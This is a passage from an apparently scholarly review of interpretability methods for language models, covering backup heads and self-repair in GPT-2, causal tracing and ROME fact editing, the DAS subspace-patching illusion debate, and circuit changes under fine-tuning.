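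On the name task, conditional co-ablation had to pick out the eight documented backups from the 141 heads that aren't name movers. Gong and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, against 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model and 0.758 for measuring their effects only after removing the name movers. When the researchers instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth when the researchers held the rescaling factors fixed, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

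The AUC is high partly because the two procedures are similar, since Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by ablating the name movers and looking for heads that responded. A freezing experiment gives more independent evidence that the backups are responsible for the repair. In the version of the task that Gong and colleagues used, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 rise in direct contribution that the freezing prevented, presumably because other components responded to the freezing.

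Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest caused a larger loss, 0.90, so the documented list probably leaves out some heads that contribute to the repair. Adding these eight to a circuit without backups also narrowed the gap between its response to losing the name movers and the full model's, from 0.47 to 0.24.

Eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the damage did even better on that measure, with a gap of 0.18. But freezing those heads barely reduced the model's performance (by 0.03). A circuit can therefore match the size of the model's response to damage without containing the heads that produce that response. This is another reason not to treat a good circuit completeness score as proof of explanatory completeness.

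The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Growth scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, covering four kinds of head, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

### Does damage switch anything on?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant. They prove that measurements of single heads in an intact model can't always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. But the backups in GPT-2 small aren't perfectly dormant, since together they contribute 0.57, more than a fifth of the intact model's logit difference. Rushing and Nanda add that these heads copy names in other kinds of text, and that they start copying them on this task too when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

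*Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and argues that what looks like repair is usually a relationship between components that was already operating before the ablation. Its main experiments use four language models that judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons account for a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the core's signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured the contribution of later components to the verdict.

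Let λ be the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the core carries no information about the verdict, and −1 when the core takes its value from a matching statement with the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on when the core fails should stay level over part of this range and then rise. The study instead found that a component's contribution E follows a nearly straight line:

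E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. If γ is positive, the component passes the core's signal on, and the researchers call it a relay. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. For example, one neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the right verdict in the intact model, but its contribution rose to as much as 3.9 as the researchers reversed the signal. An experimenter who compared only the intact and damaged runs would think a backup had taken over.

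Of 81 components downstream of the cores, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of a component's range. The researchers chose the components because their weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

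A counterweight in this sense can still support the right answer in the intact model. If the ablation counts as λ = 0, a line through the two figures for the backup name movers has own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11. At λ = 1 it gives 1.68 − 1.11 = 0.57, so the backups could fit the law exactly and still support the right name in every normal run. The term "counterweight" also covers the negative name movers, which become more favourable to the answer when the name movers are removed, but by suppressing it less.

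The two kinds of response may also have different triggers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, one after another, from the language model Pythia-410M. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copied tokens almost stopped suppressing them. The study then cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. Suppression of the answer still fell, but the backup heads did not contribute more. Their response must therefore depend on something other than that direct input, so direct links from the removed heads to later ones can't account for all self-repair.

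### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Backups are hard to find partly because most searches change one connection at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse the problem by treating the connections into a component as a logic gate. Let A₁ and A₂ be two parts that feed a third, with 1 for a clean activation and 0 for a corrupted one. The last three columns give the third part's output for each type of gate:

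| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Noising changes one 1 to a 0 in the bottom row. This leaves the output of an OR gate unchanged, so noising misses the gate's members. Denoising misses the members of an AND gate, because changing one 0 to a 1 in the top row doesn't change that gate's output. Both methods find the members of an ADDER gate.

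A search that discards connections as it goes will find only one input to an OR gate. If it corrupts A₁ first, the output doesn't change, so it leaves A₁ corrupted. A₂ is then necessary, and the search keeps it. Testing A₂ first would have kept A₁ instead, so repeated searches can return different circuits for the same behaviour if the order varies.

Chen and colleagues combine the two directions, classing a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They tested the classification on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and much less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups. The classification depends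 on both searches returning about the same number of connections, because a larger noising circuit would make some ADDER connections look like AND.

An OR gate corresponds to the hospital with two live power lines. Philosophers call this overdetermination: two causes are both at work, and either would have been enough. The generator is a case of preemption, in which one cause does the work and so keeps another from acting. Preemption isn't one of the three gates, and it defeats patching in both directions:

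| Arrangement | Found by noising one part | Found by denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both parts | Neither |
| OR | Neither | Both parts |
| ADDER | Both parts | Both parts |
| Primary part with an idle backup | Neither | The primary part only |

Noising the primary part activates the backup, which preserves the output. Denoising the backup copies its activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, but the backup was inactive in the clean run, so the patch only copies that inactive state. To find an inactive backup, an experiment must first disable the primary part, as conditional co-ablation does.

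### Is a backup a constituent?

The philosophers' accounts can treat parts that work alongside each other differently from parts that act only when another part fails. None of these philosophers discusses language models, so the two test cases here are invented. In the first, two "twin heads" both write the right answer on every prompt, and either alone is enough. In the second, a "standby head" is inactive unless an experimenter ablates the primary head, and then it writes the answer instead.

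Under the matched interlevel experiments criterion, a twin head passes the stimulation and top-down tests but fails the inhibition test, as one of a pair of kidneys would. The standby head fails both the inhibition and top-down tests. An experimenter can make it produce the answer, but only by giving it activity it never has in normal runs, which violates the matching condition. The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so it does not settle either case.

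Baumgartner and Casini reply that their test of blocking the other route handles redundancy easily, and it works for the twins. But blocking the primary head activates the standby head, so the standby head also passes the test. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter also has to record the head's activity in the undamaged model.

Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling theory excludes the standby head if only prompts count as causes. No prompt changes that head's activity in an undamaged model, so any set containing it would be coupled to the answer just as well without it. Each twin qualifies through a separate set. If ablations of these heads also count as causes, the standby head qualifies too. After the primary head is ablated, ablating the standby head changes the answer without changing the primary head, so the primary head alone is no longer coupled to the answer.

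Mark Couch proposed an older alternative in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011). He objects that mutual manipulability describes the evidence for relevance without explaining what relevance is. His definition adapts J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. A short circuit isn't enough to burn down a house, but it can be a needed member of a set of conditions, including oxygen and flammable material, that is enough. Other sets, with a fallen lantern instead of the short circuit, would also be enough. Couch likewise defines a relevant part as an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism that is sufficient, though not necessary, for a capacity. If a structure has parts A, B, C and D and needs only the first three to perform the capacity, D is irrelevant.

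Couch takes "needed" to refer to the particular occasion, so a component with a backup can still qualify, even though the system could have managed without it. A kidney that filtered some of the blood was needed for the filtering that actually took place, whatever the other kidney could have done. On this reading, the primary head is a constituent in normal runs, and the standby head is one in runs where the network is damaged. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the one that compensates, and on Couch's reading the answer depends on the run.

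Couch's reply works less well for the twin heads, because both write the whole answer on the same occasion, so neither is needed. He could say that two mechanisms are operating at once, each sufficient for the answer, and that each head is a necessary part of its own mechanism.

Jens Harbecke's account, in *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010), concerns types of event rather than single occasions. It lists alternative sets of conditions. Each set is sufficient for the phenomenon, but would not be if any condition were removed, and the phenomenon never occurs without at least one of the sets. The list must contain no superfluous alternatives. For the standby head, the list would be "primary head active, or standby head active". In undamaged models the first alternative covers every case, so the second is superfluous and the standby head is left off the list. If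 the phenomenon includes the answers of damaged models, the list must include both alternatives.

| Account | Twin heads | Standby head |
|---|---|---|
| Matched interlevel experiments | Undecided | Undecided |
| No De-Coupling, prompts as causes | Constituents, through separate sets | Not a constituent |
| No De-Coupling, ablations of these heads included | Constituents, through one set | Constituent |
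| Couch | Constituents, if two mechanisms can operate at once | Constituent only on occasions when it acts |
| Harbecke, undamaged models | Either can stand in the list, but not both | Not a constituent |
| Harbecke, damaged models included | Constituents | Constituent |

On every account that settles the question, whether a backup head is part of the circuit depends on whether the phenomenon being explained includes runs with ablated components. A circuit study should therefore state whether it explains how the intact model answers or how the model keeps answering after an ablation.

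The backup name movers in GPT-2 small fall between pure twins and pure standbys. As a group, they favour the right name in undamaged runs across prompts with many different names, so their output must vary with the prompt. They also add directly to the logit difference. This is good evidence that the group contains constituents of the mechanism for the normal answer. The increase from 0.57 to 1.68 is part of the explanation of how the model withstands damage. The total of 0.57 could come from only a few of the eight heads. Patching each head's direct path to the output between matched prompts, with the name movers intact, would show which ones contribute.

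## Factual recall: interventions that work away from the mechanism

Backup heads can hide a part of the mechanism by keeping the answer unchanged when that part is ablated. The opposite error also occurs, when an intervention changes a model's answer exactly as predicted even though it acts on a part that plays no role in how the model normally answers. Clamping an electric motor to the front wheel of a bicycle makes the bicycle move, but this doesn't show that the front wheel drives it when a cyclist pedals. The best-studied cases in language models come from research on how they recall facts.

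### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location. Their method, causal tracing, is denoising with random noise in place of a second prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the experimenter adds noise to the initial vectors of "Space Needle" to obscure which landmark the prompt names, then repeats the noised run with the clean residual stream restored at one position after one layer. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle". When Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced this prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise cut that probability from 0.923 to 0.001.

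Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring late-layer states near the end of the prompt recovered much of that loss, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. Recovery also peaked, unexpectedly, at the last token of the subject ("Needle" or a fragment of it), where restoring the stream after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only what feed-forward layers wrote at that position, they recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

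Meng and colleagues then restored the stream while keeping the later feed-forward layers at that position fixed at their corrupted outputs. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, but states from higher layers mostly kept theirs. Information about the subject therefore has to pass through the middle feed-forward layers before it can help the model recall the fact. They proposed that these layers take in the subject and write out stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

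Under the 2021 criterion, restoring a state is a stimulation experiment, and holding the feed-forward layers to their corrupted outputs is a kind of inhibition experiment. The restored values match normal activity because they come from a normal run, but the rest of the network is processing noise. Zhang and Nanda found that noise can produce a much higher peak than a substituted name, which is a reason to trust that the early site exists more than to trust its exact size. The tracing also didn't compare the layers' activity on two natural prompts, such as one about the Space Needle and one about the Colosseum, so the top-down test remains to be done.

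### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second weight matrix of one feed-forward layer. This matrix, W, turns the activations of the layer's neurons into what the layer writes to the stream. ROME treats it as a lookup table that returns a value when given a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

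1. Record the neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" after various short random texts, and average them. This is the key, k.
2. Search for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer writes it there. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W as little as possible, by a measure that protects other keys, so that it returns v when given k.

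The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C records how the neurons' activations vary together over Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, the error that the edit has to correct. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is why the edit is called rank-one. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for the original model.

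Meng and colleagues took this success as support for their account of where the model stores facts. But v comes from a search, so the layer may never write anything like it in normal use. As a stimulation experiment, the edit succeeds without meeting the matching condition.

### Tracing doesn't say where to edit

If edits work because they replace a stored fact, they should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues checked this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Tracing often pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which editing methods usually change. For each fact and layer, the researchers compared the tracing effect with the edit's rewrite score, which measures how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieves.

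At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These figures partly reflect how little ROME's success varies between layers. Its average score exceeded 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little for methods whose success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in editing success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most informative when the task was to make the model answer a noised prompt correctly, which is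 nearly what tracing itself does.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing concerns where the model carries information about a fact, while editing concerns where an intervention can best change the model's output. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but it undermines their use of editing as confirmation. If an edit would work in any of these layers, its success in one of them can't show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

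Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make this case more generally. They develop a way to find the best possible edit at a given location and describe an example in which edits at random locations changed behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

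*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching, the method used in tracing, identifies where a signal becomes effective during a run, which may be a place that only routes or combines information. Finding the weights that produce the signal takes a different experiment.

Later work also suggests that the relation between tracing and editing varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the strength of tracing effects correlated closely with editing success in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98), but much less in Dream (0.33). Even the LLaDA result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, because it compares profiles across layers, whereas they asked whether tracing a particular fact helps in choosing which layer to edit for that fact.

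A fact may not have a single location in a network. With *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such questions, tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording.

### A direction that works only when patched

Researchers can also intervene on less than a whole layer or head. An activation is a vector, and an experimenter can replace only the part of it that lies along a chosen direction. If b is the activation in the run to be changed, a is the activation from the other run, and v is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the patched activation is

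b + (v·a − v·b)v

Here v·a, the projection of a on v, measures how far a extends in the direction v. This direction can combine many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to find such a direction, trains v until the patch produces the desired answers.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed in a place that normally contributes nothing. An invented layer with two neurons illustrates how. The first neuron's activation is 2 on the Colosseum prompt and −2 on the Louvre prompt, but its output weight is 0, so it affects nothing later in the model. The second has an output weight of 4, but its activation is 0 on both prompts. The layer therefore adds nothing to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Other parts of the model produce the whole difference, which is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and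 −4 on the Louvre prompt.

An experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and patches in activations from the Colosseum prompt:

| What the patch replaces | The two neurons afterwards | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | −4 |
| First neuron | (2, 0) | −4 |
| Second neuron | (−2, 0) | −4 |
| Both neurons | (2, 0) | −4 |
| The diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 2) | 4 |

The projections on the diagonal are 1.41 for the Colosseum and −1.41 for the Louvre. The patch therefore moves the activation 2.83 units along the diagonal, which raises each neuron by 2. The second neuron is now at 2 and adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the logit difference, so the model outputs "Rome". The patch combined the first neuron's information about the landmark with the second neuron's influence on the output, although nothing connects the two neurons in a normal run.

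The diagonal passes every test in the 2021 criterion if we consider only the activation's projection onto it. The projection differs between the prompts, copying the Colosseum value into the Louvre run produces "Rome", and the reverse copy produces "Paris". Each inserted projection also occurs in a normal run. But these results come from different neurons. The first neuron passes the top-down test but has no effect on the output. The second can drive the output but fails the top-down test, and the patch sets it to a value that it never otherwise takes. Similarly, the suspect head described earlier passed each experiment on a different type of prompt. To detect the error in the diagonal's case, an experimenter has to apply the matching condition to the whole activation.

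### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the name task. They used DAS to search two locations between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. One was the neurons of the layer-8 feed-forward layer, which the 2022 study had found unimportant. The other was the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers. The figures give the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. On average, the two names have equal logits at 100, and the wrong name has the higher logit above 100.

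| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The inert part of the feed-forward direction is the part that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. In the stream, it is the part that doesn't affect where the name movers attend. Removing the inert part barely weakens the patch in the stream, but it eliminates most of the patch's effect in the feed-forward layer. Replacing that layer's whole activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. After the directional patch, the layer writes a strong signal about the names' order, which it hardly does in normal runs.

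Feed-forward layers offer many opportunities for interventions that work away from the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, each layer's output matrix converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the activation space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which a mechanism learned in training can't explain.

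They report the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in a feed-forward layer made the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's inert part, and replacing the layer's whole activation had a negligible effect.

The results also help to explain why edits succeed in so many layers. The invented layer's output weights are (0, 4). Changing them to (−4, 4) makes the layer subtract 8 on the Colosseum prompt, and the model answers "Paris". The edit connects the unused first neuron to the output, so it works even though the layer had no role in the original answer. In this small example, the edit also makes the Louvre prompt produce "Rome". ROME edits layers with thousands of neurons, so it can single out one subject more precisely.

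A rank-one edit W + abᵀ adds (b·x)a to the layer's output when its neuron activations are x. Removing the part of x along a direction v adds −(v·x)Wv, which has the same form if v may have any length. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions whose removal would reproduce real ROME edits, and found close matches in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the inert part of these directions, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by using activity that varies with the subject but normally has no effect, so its success doesn't show that the layer stores the fact. As Makelov and colleagues say, this isn't a fault in an edit, whose purpose is to change the model.

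Here is how these cases fare on the 2021 criterion:

| Proposed part | Inhibition | Stimulation | Top-down | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle feed-forward layers (causal tracing) | Met, within noised runs | Met | Not tested on two natural prompts | Met by the inserted values, but not by their surroundings |
| A layer edited with ROME | Not tested | Met | Not tested | Doubtful, as the value comes from a search |
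| Trained direction in the feed-forward layer | Partly met | Partly met | Strongly met only by the inert part | Fails: the layer writes an abnormal signal |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | Met | Met | Met | Probably met, as the whole activation has a similar effect |

### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that good directions can have a large inert part, because activations can naturally vary along dimensions that later layers ignore. If so, removing the inert part would be a bad test.

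Their example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used, with three hidden units and an output that copies the input. An input x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. Patching that unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the diagonal of the other two units also gives 5, because it sets the units to (3, 2, 1).

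Wu and colleagues removed the inert part of the third unit's direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and found that patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8. The output is this low because the vector is shorter than 1. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives the full 5, so the test does not reject this direction, which everyone accepts. But the test still can't distinguish this direction from the diagonal. Because the network has only one output, removing the inert part of the diagonal and rescaling leaves the same vector, so the diagonal also scores 5.

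Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the coordinates gives the diagonal the third unit's role. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a part. If any direction can be a part, the invented two-neuron layer contains two directions that carry the landmark's identity and whose opposite effects always cancel, but if the layer is the smallest part, it does nothing. Makelov and colleagues defend the second description for real models because attention heads and feed-forward layers have recognisably different functions, and because it would be odd for so many layers to contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

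Wu and colleagues also object that, on the name task, the patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's preferred name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiments is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. This weakens the case that the illusion is common in factual recall, but it doesn't affect the name-task result, which held on new names and sentence templates, or the result with random weights.

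Finally, Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases would be interesting evidence of "latent causal structure" rather than an illusion. That is reasonable if the phenomenon to be explained is what an experimenter can make the network do. The second neuron in the invented layer can make the model output "Rome", but it doesn't help to explain why the undamaged model outputs "Rome" when asked about the Colosseum.

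### Matching an activation vector

Craver and colleagues required an intervention to produce activity of the same kind and in the same range as normal activity. For a neuron's firing rate, this means checking whether one number falls within the normal range. An activation vector is harder to check because each of its numbers can be normal even when the combination isn't.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce activations outside the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate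 axes. They also found that DAS and two other common methods produce such activations in practice.

Some departures from normal activations are harmless. For example, setting the first neuron of the invented layer to 50 would change nothing, because its output weight is 0. Grant and colleagues contrast such cases with "pernicious" ones, in which an abnormal activation opens a route that the network doesn't normally use. They add that the harm depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

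It would therefore be too strict to demand that every number in a patched vector fit with every other. That rule would reject patching the third unit of the toy network, which puts the units at (1, 0, 5) although the first and third normally agree. For claims about how a network normally works, a more suitable matching condition has three requirements:

- **Same direction.** The patch should change the activation in the way that a change of prompt does. In the two-neuron layer, going from the Louvre to the Colosseum changes the neurons by (4, 0), but the diagonal patch changes them by (2, 2).
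- **Same range.** The change should be no larger than those that occur normally. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.
- **Values the network produces.** The combination should occur on some real prompt, at least in the respects that affect later components.

Copying a component's whole activation from a matched prompt satisfies all three at that component. Later components may still receive an unusual mixture of activations, because everything else in the run keeps its old values.

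### Checking for a match

Some researchers now report such comparisons. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied how Google's Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer. After each type of intervention, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals (1 means the same direction) and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Ninety per cent of the similarities between pairs of normal activations fell between 0.997 and 1, so a similarity could exceed 0.99 and still fall below that range. The study's control is more persuasive because the same interventions one position later disturbed the activations about as much but affected the stated confidence markedly differently, so disturbance alone can't explain the result.

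*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, automates the comparison. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the average is greater than 2. This distance measures each deviation relative to how much activations normally vary in that direction. The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the outputs. The distance threshold is too low for large vectors, because small deviations in many dimensions add up. If activations with 768 dimensions followed a bell curve, as the method assumes, a typical one would be about √768 ≈ 28 from the average, so the library would flag nearly all of them. Patching a real constituent should also have a large effect, so a large effect isn't a sign of error.

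Distance may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every normal test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. They then tested whether a patched activation's distance from its nearest normal neighbours could identify those interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance did worse than guessing in every model, with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, normal-looking change can be enough to activate a planted route, whereas an intervention that works without one often needs a larger change.

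Looking at what happened later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within its range from normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test identified the misleading successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some of these cases, but no version was reliable in all of them.

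Trained directions were especially likely to use the planted routes. On the pronoun task, when these routes involved visibly abnormal neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. In models without planted routes, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, and no whole-activation patch did. The exception was a version of DAS that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of its successes on subject-verb agreement relied on out-of-range neurons. These figures suggest that ordinary patching rarely depends on such neurons, but the test would have missed nearly all routes that involve only abnormal combinations.

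Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose the simpler check of comparing every directional patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the two-neuron layer, patching the diagonal adds 8 to the logit difference, patching the direction perpendicular to it subtracts 8, and patching both neurons changes nothing.

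Such excesses are common in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, the typical DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objective rewards a larger effect until the new answer's probability reaches 1, so training favours directions whose effect is opposed by parts of the activation that the patch does not transfer. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect of the whole-activation patch, most of the excess disappeared.

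The comparison can't distinguish an illusory excess from a real signal that something else cancels, because the whole activation has no effect in either case. It does show how much of a trained direction's effect the network itself produces at that place. In the name task, the network produces none of the effect at the feed-forward layer, where the direction scored 46.7 per cent and the whole activation scored −8.

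## Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

In the circuit studies described so far, the top-down experiment consisted of running another prompt and recording an attention head's activity. This changes the input but not the behaviour, which, as Baumgartner and Casini point out, is the relation between inputs and outputs. Training can change that relation. An edit such as ROME can too, but the experimenter chooses which layer it changes. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, can alter any weight, so researchers can see which parts change when the behaviour does. This is a literal test of the top-down condition in Craver's 2007 criterion, and *The Neuroscience Lens* notes that interpretability researchers rarely test that condition.

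### Which box holds the apple?

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) provides much of what is needed to test Craver's condition, although it wasn't designed to do so. Its prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time, while Meta's Llama-7B is right 66 per cent of the time. Two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reach 82 per cent, although their extra training did not include this task. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, reaches only 67 per cent.

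Working back from the output with path patching, the researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B, counting a head once for each position where it matters. The heads form four groups:

1. *Structure readers* (5 heads) work at the first mention of the box's letter and collect information about that part of the list.
2. *Position detectors* (20) work at the letter's second mention, in the question, and pick up where in the list the box came.
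3. *Position transmitters* (7) carry this to the last word.
4. *Value fetchers* (40) use it to attend to the right object and copy its name.

The middle groups could instead have been passing on the box's letter or the object's name. The researchers tested this by patching in the heads' outputs from a second prompt, which had different boxes and objects and whose answer was the third object listed. The model then tended to answer with the third object in the original prompt, so these heads mostly carry a position. The structure readers did not respond clearly to any of the tests, and their name describes only where they attend.

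On its own, the circuit is as accurate as the whole of Llama-7B, but it isn't complete. Ablating the position transmitters reduces the circuit's accuracy to 2 per cent, while the full model still scores 23 per cent.

### The same heads in better models

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, with all other heads mean-ablated. The circuit kept 97 per cent of Vicuna's accuracy, 89 per cent of Goat's and 88 per cent of FLoat's, while random sets of heads scored almost nothing. New searches in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads, each including 54 of the original 72. They conclude that fine-tuning kept the old circuit and added components to it.

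The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Path patching ranks heads but provides no cutoff. The researchers kept the top 90 in Llama-7B and the top 200 in each fine-tuned model before pruning, so the difference in circuit size partly reflects their choice of cutoff. When they ran Goat's 175 heads in the original Llama-7B, accuracy rose to 77 per cent, higher than with either the 72-head circuit or the full model, so at least some of the supposedly new heads must have been useful before fine-tuning.

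A high faithfulness score in both models is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models had performed badly. The circuits found before fine-tuning already had faithfulness scores above 75 per cent, because a circuit can reproduce a model's failures too. Fine-tuning kept most of the components but changed the connections between them two to three times as much as the components themselves. Counting shared heads would not reveal these changes, although Prakash and colleagues did find the four groups linked in the same order in Goat.

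### Patching between models

Prakash and colleagues introduced *cross-model activation patching* to trace the improvement. This method copies an activation from one model into another running the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs from Goat into Llama-7B raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised it considerably.

This shows where in the network the improvement is present, but not which part training changed to produce it. A value fetcher's output depends on Goat's earlier computations, so the value fetchers may work better only because they receive a clearer position signal.

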